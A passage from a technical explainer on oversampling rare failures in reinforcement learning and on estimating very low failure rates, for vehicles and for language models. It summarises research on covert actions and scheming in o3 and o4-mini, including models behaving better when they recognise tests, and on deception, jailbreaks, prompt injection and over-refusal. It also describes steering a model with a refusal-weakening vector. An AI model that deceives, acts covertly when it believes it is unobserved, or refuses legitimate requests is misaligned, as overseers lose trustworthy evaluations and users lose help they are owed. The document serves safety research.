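| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

At natural rates, SAMPLR and naive grounding performed equally well, so the extra practice on ice did not make SAMPLR's agent too cautious. At 40 per cent ice, SAMPLR scored about twice as high as the best other method. About 1 track in 2,100 has that much ice under the natural distribution, so a gain of 100 points on such tracks adds about 0.05 points to the natural average, too little to show up in the first row. A designer would therefore have reason to prefer SAMPLR here for its performance in rare bad conditions, since its average return is no better.

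Uncorrected replay did worst at every ice rate. Its training tracks had too little ice, probably because drivers earn more on ice-free tracks and the estimated regret grows with the return. The designer therefore has to measure how often each hazard appears in training to know whether to expect too much confidence or too much caution.

The experiment is limited because it measured scores, not crashes, and because ice was hundreds of times more common per tile on the ordinary tracks than it is per crossing in the yard. SAMPLR also had ideal conditions, with a perfect second simulator and exact probabilities for the remaining ice. Jiang and colleagues suggest learning the simulator and probabilities from data when they are not available, but did not test how much this would reduce accuracy.

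### Comparing the corrections

| Correction | What the designer needs | What it leaves unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive grounding | A simulator that draws hidden conditions at natural frequencies | Adds no practice with rare hidden conditions |
| Importance weights | p and q for every episode or step | Noise when p and q differ greatly over many steps |
| SAMPLR | A simulator that can restore any state, the natural frequencies, and the probability of each hidden condition given the history | Adds no crashes if the hazard leaves no trace |
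| Odds correction | p and q, and failures that look as they do naturally | Corrects predictions, not the policy |
| Recalibration on natural data | Natural episodes that include failures | Corrects predictions, not the policy |

The first three corrections act during training, so they can produce the right policy. Naive grounding is the easiest and should be the default when ordinary training already includes enough failures. Importance weights are better for a rare hazard that the designer can switch on once per episode, such as the yard's ice, because each episode needs only one weight. SAMPLR makes most sense when the agent discovers a hazard gradually and has to learn how to respond. It also avoids the product of weights that makes long episodes noisy.

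An error in the natural failure frequency, p, distorts the odds correction just as it distorts importance weights. Recalibrating on natural episodes does not require p as a separate input, but those episodes must contain enough failures to estimate it.

### Checking calibration on natural episodes

A designer can test any of these corrections by comparing predictions with outcomes in natural episodes held out from training. Before each episode, the predictor estimates the probability of failure. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of failures, which the designer compares with the actual number.

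Small errors take far more crossings to detect than large ones. A predictor that still gives every fast crossing a 10 per cent chance of a crash predicts 5 crashes in 50 crossings. If it were right, a run of 50 without a crash would happen only 0.5 per cent of the time. In 100,000 fast crossings, a correct predictor predicts 10 crashes, and one that doubles the risk predicts 20. If the doubled risk were right, 10 or fewer crashes would occur about 1 per cent of the time. The designer needs a test of about this size because an error only slightly larger than a doubling reverses the decision under the 5,000 penalty.

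Some common measures, such as expected calibration error, are unsuitable for rare failures. Suppose a predictor gives every fast crossing a risk of 0.0009 when the true risk is 0.0001. Its expected calibration error is 0.0008, lower than any average in Liu's study, but it overstates the risk ninefold and would make the vehicle drive slowly when it should drive fast. The error shows up in the ratio of expected to actual failures and in the calibration intercept, which would be about −2.2.

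The designer should also make the comparison separately for each recognisable situation. In the example with two gates, the corrected predictor passes the overall test because it overestimates the risk at one gate and underestimates it at the other by the same amount. Counting crashes separately at each gate would reveal both errors, but it requires enough crossings at each one.

If the check finds an error, the number of failures limits how the designer can correct it. Ten crashes are enough to adjust the intercept, which shifts the log-odds of all predictions by the same amount. Fitting a curve, as isotonic regression does, requires many more failures spread across the range of predictions. The designer should then repeat the check on new episodes, because the corrected predictor will fit the old ones too well.

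This test can miss over-caution in the policy. A vehicle that has learned to drive slowly never crashes on ice, and its natural episodes contain no fast crossings to compare with the predictions. The designer therefore also has to run a fast policy, preferably in a simulator where ice appears at its natural frequency, and compare the two policies' average returns. Any later change to how the vehicle drives also changes how often it fails, so the designer has to recheck any predictor of the vehicle's own failures after each round of training.

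## Oversampling failures when training language models and agents

The yard's designer can switch ice on, estimate how often it forms and see whether the vehicle crashed. It is harder for a developer training a language model to create the conditions for a failure, estimate how often they occur and tell whether the model failed.

For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far. For an agent that operates a computer, the state also includes the open pages, the files and the results of earlier commands. An action can be a single token, but for simplicity a whole response, click or command counts as one action here.

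The natural distribution is whatever users will ask, and developers know it only in part. Logs show past use, but people ask for different things when a new model can do more. Red-teaming prompts, which testers write to provoke failures, have no natural frequency. Developers therefore usually cannot compute the importance weight p/q.

A second model, the judge, often labels which responses are failures, and its mistakes matter more when failures are rare. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is a failure, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1 safe response in 1,000. It then flags about 11 of every 10,000 responses, and about 10 of those are safe. Penalising all the flagged responses would mostly teach the model being trained to avoid whatever sets off false alarms.

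### One failure in 625 groups

A common way to train language models is to sample a group of responses to the same prompt and compare them. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that use websites, gives the standard formula for a response's advantage, (r − μ)/σ, where r is the response's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable.

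If a model fails once in 10,000 responses on every prompt, a group of 16 contains a failure with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 1 in 625. In the other 624 groups, every response gets the same reward for safety, so the safety reward has no effect on the update. Differences in helpfulness still affect the update and can push the model towards the failure if riskier responses look more helpful.

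When a failure does appear, dividing by σ removes the effect of its severity on the advantages. With 15 equally good responses and one failure, the failure gets an advantage of −3.75 and each of the others gets 0.25, whether the penalty is 1 point or 20,000. The yard's two penalties would therefore give the agent the same training signal, as they would with clipped rewards. If the safe responses differ in helpfulness, a very large penalty also makes those differences negligible after the division, so each safe response still gets about 0.25.

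Oversampling helps most when failures cluster on certain prompts. Suppose the overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but all failures come from 1 prompt in 1,000, on which the model fails 10 per cent of the time. At natural frequencies, only about 1 group in 1,200 contains a failure. A developer who finds those prompts and trains on them will see a failure in about 81 per cent of groups.

### A training procedure

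A training run that oversamples failures can proceed as follows:

1. Collect failures from real use and from red-teaming, and have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts.
2. Sort the failures by cause, and keep some whole categories out of training for testing.
3. Generate variants of the remaining failures with different topics, wording, tools and conversation lengths. For each risky case, add a similar one in which the model should simply help.
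4. Mix these cases with a large share of ordinary tasks.
5. Sample several responses to each prompt, and reward both safe conduct and ordinary helpfulness.
6. Test the new model on the held-out failures and on ordinary requests, then search for new failures.

Redwood Research tried an early form of this loop in 2022 with a classifier trained to detect story continuations that described injuries. People searched for examples it missed, and the researchers added those to its training data. The recent studies apply similar ideas to models that hold conversations and carry out tasks.

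The ordinary tasks and the harmless look-alikes guard against over-refusal, in which a model turns down requests it should help with. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask a certain question about pesticides intends harm, and nothing in the conversation shows who. Helping scores 1 for an honest user and −500 for a malicious one, and refusing scores 0. Helping then scores about 0.5 on average, so the model should help. If 1 in 10 training conversations comes from a malicious user, the average falls to about −49 and the model learns to refuse everyone.

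The model cannot observe the user's purpose directly. If the wording reveals that purpose, extra harmful examples need not cause over-refusal, but the model has to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) notes that stronger safety training can lead models to refuse harmless prompts. It names two tests for this, XSTest and OR-Bench, which use requests that sound risky but are harmless in context.

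Generic harmless data may not be enough to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless examples may need to resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts the cues that set off refusals from the harmful training set, then writes harmless training requests that contain the same cues. In one setting with Llama 2, adding a general instruction dataset sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while adding the matched requests kept those refusals much lower and still improved safety.

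### Decisive steps instead of whole tasks

An agent's failed attempt at a task may contain dozens of routine steps and only one bad decision. Liu and colleagues tested whether training should concentrate on such decisions. They started with two Qwen3-VL models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that had already learned to imitate successful runs on websites.

An automatic search compared a successful run of a task with a failed run, or a short success with a longer one. It looked for the last point where the two runs had similar states but different actions, and where the nearby steps fitted the suspected cause of the failure. It kept the successful run's state and action. This produced 4,500 examples, compared with more than 150,000 in the imitation data.

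In training, the agent proposes several actions for a saved state, and each gets a reward between 0 and 1 based on how closely it matches the known good action. The algorithm compares the actions with one another only if their rewards differ and at least one reward reaches a minimum. Without that minimum, the least bad of several wrong actions would get a positive advantage. If a group of actions doesn't meet both conditions, the agent can instead learn by imitating the known good action.

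| Tasks completed, 8-billion-parameter agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 82.7% | 59.4% | 55.4% |
| Trained on all steps | 84.4% | 60.8% | 53.0% |
| Trained on decisive steps | 86.4% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Decisive steps, without the imitation fallback | 84.7% | 60.6% | 56.7% |

Training on decisive steps beat training on all steps by 2.0 to 5.7 percentage points. On WebTailBench, training on all steps left the agent worse than it was before training. However, choosing the right steps was not enough by itself, since most of the gain on Online-Mind2Web disappeared without imitation for the rejected groups.

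The agent can observe the states that this method oversamples, so the extra practice should distort its estimate of risk less than extra hidden hazards would. But the training never runs the proposed actions in a browser, so a different action that would have worked counts as wrong, and the agent doesn't learn what happens after its own mistakes.

### Which failures to repeat when training a judge

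Models trained to judge other models' responses also need examples of failures, and oversampling those failures can make the judges worse. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) trained an open model, Gemma-4-26B, to grade chatbot responses in mental-health, companion and coaching conversations. The judge scores responses on six scales, including the safety of any advice and whether the chatbot keeps appropriate boundaries instead of encouraging dependence. The researchers trained it to imitate a blend of three commercial models' scores, weighted using one psychologist's ratings.

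About 17 per cent of the responses were failures, meaning they scored below a critical threshold on at least one scale. Keeman and Keeman first included three copies of each failure in the training data. But 92 per cent of the failures involved advice or boundaries, and 69 per cent involved nothing else. Tripling them raised the share of boundary failures in the training data from 17 to 36 per cent and the share of advice failures from 6 to 13 per cent. The judge then gave low scores on those scales indiscriminately. In the next version, the researchers left these common failures at their natural frequency and oversampled only the rarer kinds.

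| Judge compared with its target scores | Before training | All failures tripled | Only rarer kinds oversampled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on advice (1 is perfect) | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on boundaries | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.735 |
| Agreement on the overall score | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Share of failures caught | 22% | 37% | 49% |

Selective oversampling undid most of the damage, but agreement on advice and boundaries stayed slightly below the untrained model's. Recalibrating the scores of the judge trained with tripled failures recovered only about 16 per cent of the gap in overall agreement, because that judge had ranked responses in the wrong order. The odds correction could not have fixed the ranking either, because it never changes the order of predictions.

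This evidence is limited because it comes from supervised training and a target that depends heavily on one psychologist. But if a developer used a judge that wrongly marked down advice to supply rewards, it would push the chatbot towards withholding advice, even if the chatbot's own training conversations had the right mix.

### Training against covert actions

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research, which led the evaluations and built training environments. The two organizations studied covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. Two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, learned to read written principles and reason about them before acting. The principles prohibit covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations.

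Different researchers built the training and test environments, using different methods. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini, about a 30-fold reduction. Some rare but serious failures remained.

The improvement was much smaller on conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, where ordinary deception, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing so, fell from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns that the two measurements use different methods, so the reductions are not directly comparable. Even so, a thirtyfold improvement in constructed tests may not carry over to everyday use.

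One possible explanation is that the models recognised that they were being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being evaluated from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they added such thoughts. The models also became more aware of being tested after the anti-scheming training, as they did after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Better recognition of tests could, in principle, produce a very large apparent improvement on its own. Suppose a model acts covertly in 13 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If training only taught it to recognise 97 per cent of the tests, the measured rate would fall to 0.4 per cent while its behaviour in real use stayed the same. OpenAI's results do not show an effect that extreme, and the drop in deception in realistic conversations suggests that part of the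 improvement is genuine. OpenAI concludes that awareness of being tested could explain some of the reduction.

Oversampling can make this confounder worse. Constructed failures often share features, such as a conveniently placed temptation, and a model that recognizes them can learn to behave well only where they appear. Variants of failures from real use should help, because they give the model fewer clues that it is in a test.

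The principles also favour caution by instructing a model to assume a violation when it is uncertain, and to refuse and escalate if it cannot comply. OpenAI's announcement gives no rate of unnecessary refusals, so it does not show how much helpfulness, if any, was lost in achieving the reduction.

### Automated researchers and the side effects they found

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Each agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a method, trained an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes, and received scores on three to five benchmarks for the failure it was targeting. The agents could not use benchmark data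 or learn from a stronger model's answers.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, most of which combined several sources of training data. Of all the methods, 94 per cent used templates, 88 per cent used public datasets and 74 per cent used the trained model's own responses. Adversarial additions such as injected instructions or false premises appeared in 41 per cent, and 55 per cent used pairs of examples that differed in only one relevant respect. Few methods used reinforcement learning because the training time was short, so the study is better evidence about failure data than about reinforcement learning.

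The best method against deception used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to correct the false statement and continue normally from the true one, so it could not succeed by contradicting everything. This method closed 82 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. The best human proposal for the same failure, which focused on prompts where the model had contradicted its own beliefs, scored lower. This is not a fair comparison of the two kinds of data, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

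More training data did not generally help. Among methods for the same kind of failure, only those against power seeking clearly scored higher with more examples. The median training set ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. Variety in the benchmarks mattered more. Agents working on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, were shown scores from only one benchmark. Their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that benchmark but only 2 per cent on a second, and it widened the gap by 12 per cent on a third. In the main experiment, which used several benchmarks per failure, the top methods improved scores on a held-out benchmark for all ten failures.

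Chen and colleagues checked for side effects with 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following tasks. They rejected a method only if its 95 per cent confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. This check can miss a drop of about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell under all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

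Over-refusal was a bigger obstacle in a later experiment, in which twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. A judge scored each version on 548 adversarial conversations, and the researchers rejected versions that refused too much, lost coherence, became significantly worse on any of the ten failures or showed more awareness of being tested. Of 340 versions, 73 failed these checks, 69 of them at least partly because of over-refusal. The best version that passed scored 21.6. The highest-scoring rejected version reached 48.0 but refused too much, so a developer who looked only at the safety score would have chosen it.

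Experiments on jailbreaks alone showed the same pattern. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, methods rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80 per cent of the gap, while accepted methods closed 29 per cent. In the most extreme jailbreak experiment, a model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58 per cent.

In the larger experiment, the judge looked for over-refusal in the same adversarial conversations that it scored for safety, so a model could pass and still refuse too many ordinary users. The test-awareness check relied on signs in the conversation, such as a model stating that it was being evaluated, so a model that recognised the test without showing it would pass.

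### From a few per cent to one in 10,000

Failures were frequent at the start of all these studies. The covert-action rates before training were 8.7 and 13 per cent, and the smaller web agent failed on 17 to 45 per cent of tasks. Chen and colleagues used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored below 0.9 out of 1, to leave room for improvement.

The training signal gets weaker as failures become rarer. At a failure rate of 13 per cent, about 89 per cent of groups of 16 responses contain at least one failure. That share falls to about 6 per cent at a failure rate of 0.4 per cent, and to 0.16 per cent at a rate of 1 in 10,000. A method that works well at first may therefore stall long before failures are as rare as the developer needs, unless the developer keeps finding prompts that provoke them.

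The effect of reducing common failures on much rarer ones depends on whether they share a cause. If a model misreports its work for the same reason in obvious and obscure situations, training on the obvious ones could reduce misreporting in both. But the failures that remain after training may have a different cause, as with the driving agents that had learned to handle their old crashes and still crashed on other tracks. None of the language-model results establishes whether reducing common failures also reduces much rarer ones.

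Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rare or unknown failures often have no benchmark, which leaves automated researchers with nothing to optimise. They suggest predicting new failures from those of earlier models and building full tests from a few examples of each newly discovered failure. Tests also need to be larger. If a model passed all 548 conversations in their audit, its true failure rate on such conversations could still be about 1 in 180. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations without a failure, or a method designed to estimate the probability of rare outputs.

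## Measuring failure rates far below one in a thousand

The figure of 30,000 clean conversations comes from the rule of three, a statistical result that applies to any agent whose episodes are independent. If such an agent fails with probability p, it completes n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This probability falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so n clean episodes rule out failure rates above about 3/n at 95 per cent confidence.

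To show that the yard vehicle crashes in fewer than 1 crossing in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 crossings without a crash, or about 47,000 with one crash. Even a vehicle that meets the target will often fail the crash-free test. If it crashes once in 20,000 crossings on average, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 without a crash. For a 90 per cent chance, it would have to crash no more than about once in 285,000 crossings.

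### Comparing two policies by counting

Showing that training made failures rarer takes far more data. Let p₁ and p₂ be the failure rates before and after training. The usual formula for the number of episodes per policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the test at the two-sided 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 gives it an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, known as its power. For a fall in the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.00015 / 0.0000000025, or about 470,000 episodes for each policy. The tester would expect about 47 failures before training and 24 after.

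| Change in failure rate | Episodes per policy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 107,000 |

In a simulator, the tester can reduce the number of crossings needed by running both policies under the same conditions with the same random seeds. Only the crossings in which exactly one policy crashes then affect the comparison. If the new policy prevents half of the old crashes and causes no new ones, about 160,000 crossings with each policy are enough. If the two policies never crash in the same crossing, this method doesn't reduce the number needed.

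### The ideal proposal

Importance sampling makes failures common in the test and counts each one as its weight p/q. The best possible proposal, as Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, explain, samples only failures, in their natural proportions:

q*(x) = p(x)/μ if x is a failure, and 0 otherwise,

where μ is the failure rate. Every sample is then a failure with a weight of exactly μ, so the estimate has zero variance and a single episode gives the right answer. If the fast yard vehicle always crashes on ice and never on dry ground, the ideal proposal puts ice in every test crossing. Each crossing ends in a crash that counts as 0.0001.

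Nobody can build this proposal for a real task, because that requires knowing every failure and the failure rate being estimated, but practical methods try to approximate it. (If a proposal controls only the starting conditions and chance decides the rest, the best choice is Uesato and colleagues' square-root rule.) These methods could need far fewer episodes than direct counting, which takes about 10¹¹ episodes to estimate a rate of one in a billion to within 10 per cent.

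### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting needs no proposal. The tester chooses a score that rises as an episode gets closer to failure, and a series of levels L₁ to L_K, the last of which is the failure itself. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give the formula behind the method, which amounts to

P(failure) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂ | reached L₁) × … × P(reach L_K | reached L_K₋₁).

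Suppose the score is how close the yard vehicle comes to the loading dock, with levels at 2 metres, 1 metre, half a metre and contact. A test could go like this:

1. Run 1,000 crossings from the gate. In 108 of them, the vehicle comes within 2 metres of the dock.
2. Save the simulator state at the moment each of those 108 reached the level. Start 1,000 new runs from these states, picked at random and given new random seeds. In 95, the vehicle comes within 1 metre.
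3. Start 1,000 runs from the states saved at 1 metre. In 102, it comes within half a metre.
4. Start 1,000 runs from the states saved at half a metre. In 97, it hits the dock.

The estimate is 0.108 × 0.095 × 0.102 × 0.097 = 0.0001015, or about 1 crash in 9,850 crossings. If each true probability is 0.1 and the runs are independent, the standard error is about 19 per cent. Direct counting would need roughly 280,000 crossings for the same precision. In practice, many runs are correlated because they share a saved state, so the real error is larger.

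Splitting, like restart methods for training, begins episodes from saved dangerous states. Unlike those methods, it recovers the natural frequency of failure by multiplying the probabilities of reaching each level from the previous one. An adaptive version sets each level during the test, for example at the score that the top tenth of episodes reached.

Splitting works only if the score rises before the failure. On invisible ice, the fast vehicle can go straight from an ordinary score to a crash, and the last factor in the product is then almost as small as the failure rate.

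### Why temporal-difference learning can need less data

Temporal-difference learning can save data for a similar reason. If an episode returns 1 when it ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the value u(s) of a state is the probability of failure from there, and it satisfies

u(s) = Σ P(s′|s) · u(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Counting estimates u(s) from complete episodes that pass through s. Temporal-difference methods learn from single steps and fit them together, so a step that the tester observes in one episode improves the estimates for every state that can lead to it. In the dock example, 1,000 short runs from each of the four stages would give the same 19 per cent error as splitting, even if no single run went through all four.

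Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, prove how large the saving can be for a version of the method that estimates the transition probabilities from data and then solves the equations for u directly. They consider a chain of n states in which the process moves at most one state at a time and tends to stay near a few favoured ones. The probability of leaving at the rare end shrinks exponentially with n, so the data required for counting grows exponentially. The data required for the temporal-difference method grows more slowly than n³.

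Cheng and Weare's theorem guarantees that the error grows no faster than n³ if the data include enough starts from every state, reasonably likely steps connect the states, and long jumps are very unlikely. When they drew the starts from the chain's natural long-run distribution instead, the error again grew exponentially, and with 80 states the method usually gave no estimate, probably because the data missed some states. Recordings of ordinary operation are therefore a poor basis for this method. The tester has to start runs throughout the dangerous region, which a simulator with saved states allows.

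Ice in the yard violates another condition, because it appears in a single step with a probability of 1 in 10,000, leaving no chain of likelier steps to learn. The proof also applies only to values stored in a table, not to neural networks. Cheng and Weare note that ordinary step-by-step updates converge very slowly when events are rare.

### Learning a proposal step by step

Corso and colleagues train a neural network to act as the proposal. As in adaptive stress testing, the network controls the disturbances, but it tries to reproduce failures in their natural proportions instead of looking for the most likely one. In each state s, the ideal network would choose disturbance a with probability

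(natural probability of a in s) × P(failure after a in s) / P(failure from s).

Suppose a gust occurs with probability 0.01, and the vehicle crashes with probability 0.1 after a gust and 0.001 without one. The ideal proposal then triggers a gust about half the time.

Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020), in *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*, had already used reinforcement learning to make rare paths typical in models from physics, but their method chooses each next state directly, which most simulators do not allow. Corso and colleagues' more accurate version repeats these steps:

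1. Run a batch of episodes, with the current network choosing the disturbances.
2. Rank the episodes by how close they came to failing, and temporarily treat a fixed share of the worst as failures. As the network improves, this temporary threshold approaches the real one.
3. Adjust the network to make the disturbances in those episodes more probable, in proportion to the episodes' importance weights.

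The final estimate uses all the episodes and their weights. The test used a controller that balances a pendulum for 20 steps against random pushes and fails about once in 40,000 to 50,000 episodes. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right. Each method was given 50,000 episodes, and the test was repeated ten times.

| Average error, as a share of the true rate | Pushes from a fixed list | Pushes of any size |
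| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct counting | 99% | 103% |
| Cross-entropy method, best version | 51% | 25% |
| Value-based network, best version | 35% | 30% |
| Policy gradient, one proposal | 22% | 51% |
| Policy gradient, best number of proposals | 11% | 10% |

Direct counting would need two to three million episodes to match the last row. The "true" rates are uncertain by about 10 per cent, because the five million directly sampled episodes used to estimate them contained only about 100 to 130 failures. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the best version is more accurate than that. Early trials with many disturbances per step failed altogether.

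*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applies a learned proposal to real vehicles. Neural networks control the surrounding cars and learn when to attempt a dangerous manoeuvre, and importance weights correct the results to match the frequencies of natural driving. Training removes the uneventful states and joins the critical ones together, an idea Liu and Feng justify with their variance argument. The paper reports tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than natural driving. For validation, a real automated vehicle drove on highway and urban test tracks amid simulated traffic.

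At the lower end of that range, a comparison that takes 470,000 natural episodes would take 470. But the weights only correct the results to match the model of ordinary drivers that Feng and colleagues fitted to traffic data. If real drivers cut in more often than the modelled ones, the estimated crash rate will be wrong despite its precision. Work at the University of Michigan, where they developed the method, has since moved from testing towards training on near misses.

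### A precise estimate that is too low

When pushes could be any size and the method used only one proposal, Corso and colleagues' policy gradient method underestimated the failure rate by 51 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points over the ten repeats. The proposal tended to learn to knock the pendulum over in one direction and miss failures in the other. Because the ten estimates agreed so closely, a tester who saw only them would have mistaken them for accurate ones.

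The same thing can happen in the yard. Suppose the fast vehicle crashes on ice in 1 crossing in 10,000 and hits a reversing lorry in another 1 in 10,000, and the tester knows only about the ice. The proposal puts ice in half of 1,000 test crossings. About 500 of them end in a crash, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimated rate is therefore 0.0001, half the true rate of 0.0002, with a standard error of only about 3 per cent of the estimate.

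This estimator is unbiased, since a lorry can still reverse into the vehicle's path in the dry half of the test. That happens in about 1 test in 20. The crash then has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to 0.0021, about ten times the true rate. In the other 19 tests, the estimate is half the true rate, with a narrow interval around it.

### Checks for missing failures

Using several proposals is the most direct protection. In the pendulum test, using two proposals, each specialised in one direction, reduced the average bias from −51 to −4 per cent. Dividing p by the average of the proposals' probabilities gives a less noisy combined estimate than weighting each sample by its own proposal alone. It also helps to compare the separate estimates first. If they differ by more than their intervals allow, at least one proposal is missing some failures. Agreement is less informative, because proposals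 that start from the same failure log can miss the same failures.

Running natural episodes in parallel limits the rate of failures that the proposals could have missed. If 30,000 natural crossings contain no failure of an unfamiliar kind, the rule of three puts the rate of such failures below about 1 in 10,000, which is no tighter than the limit from direct counting. A tester who claims a total rate of 1 in 100,000 after 30,000 natural crossings is therefore relying mostly on the search having found every kind of failure. Natural episodes can still quickly show that an estimate is too low. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, there would be only a 0.4 per cent chance of five or more failures in 100,000 crossings.

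The effective sample size can be misleadingly high here too, as it was for the missed ice. In the lorry example, all 500 crashes on ice have equal weights, so the effective number of failures is 500, the highest possible. It falls to 1.1 when a lorry crash appears in the sample. A high value is therefore only weak evidence that an estimate is right, though a low one is a good reason to distrust it.

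A tester can also check the whole procedure with planted failures. For example, a colleague makes the simulated vehicle's brakes fail under one combination of load and temperature, and calculates that this combination occurs in 1 crossing in 50,000. The tester then repeats the search and the estimate without knowing what the fault is. The estimated failure rate should rise by about 0.00002. Finding ten out of ten such faults would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the procedure finds at least 74 per cent of faults of that kind, though natural failures may be harder to find than the ones a colleague thinks of.

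### Rare outputs of language models

A language model that answers a million queries a day and fails on one in a million will fail about once a day. Such a failure may be rare because the prompt that causes it is unusual, or because the model responds badly to an ordinary prompt only once in many attempts.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often small models would choose a particular token when given random text of eight types. The models always chose their most probable next token, so only rare prompts produced rare outputs. Wu and Hilton first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens with true frequencies between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

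Importance sampling did best. It changed the prompts to make the target token more likely and reweighted the results. The main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, splits each record into two parts and recombines parts from different prompts, as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Quadratic Logit Decomposition was less accurate, but it does not have to find a prompt that triggers the output. Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling would fail on a model that computes a cryptographic hash, because nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, even though that output's frequency is easy to estimate.

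The results cover single tokens and artificial text. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to known frequencies, which a developer would not have. They needed this adjustment because their scoring rule could not score an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu replace that rule and apply multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may be preferable to underestimating in a safety audit.

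Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied rare responses to a fixed prompt. They put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B. When they took only the model's most probable answer to each question, 1.6 per cent of the answers were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 answers per question at random, 74 per cent of the questions received at least one harmful answer.

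To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, they build an unsafe version of the model by adding to its internal activity a vector that weakens its tendency to refuse. They sample answers from a blend of the unsafe and original models, then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the blend. The estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

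The evidence is weaker for the smallest probabilities. The reference estimates used 10,000 samples per question, so a question with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce no harmful answers 37 per cent of the time. The comparison left out questions with no harmful answers. A question with exactly one harmful answer could have a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge.

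Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated harm probability. With Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about 1 in 8 million for one question and 28 per cent for a paraphrase of it. An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to other wordings of the same request.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small sample of prompts to predict how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment is to produce a bad output. They estimate this probability for each prompt in the sample, take the ten highest values, and extrapolate the trend to larger samples. If P is the probability for the worst prompt in a sample, −log P falls as a power of the sample size. For example, if P were 10⁻⁶ for the worst of 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 1,000, −log₁₀ P would have fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Falling by another third with each tenfold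 increase, it would reach 2.67 for 10,000 prompts and 1.78 for 100,000, where the worst prompt would produce the bad output about once in 60 attempts.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, were too low 72 per cent of the time. The largest deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test sample. All prompts came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users start asking for different things.

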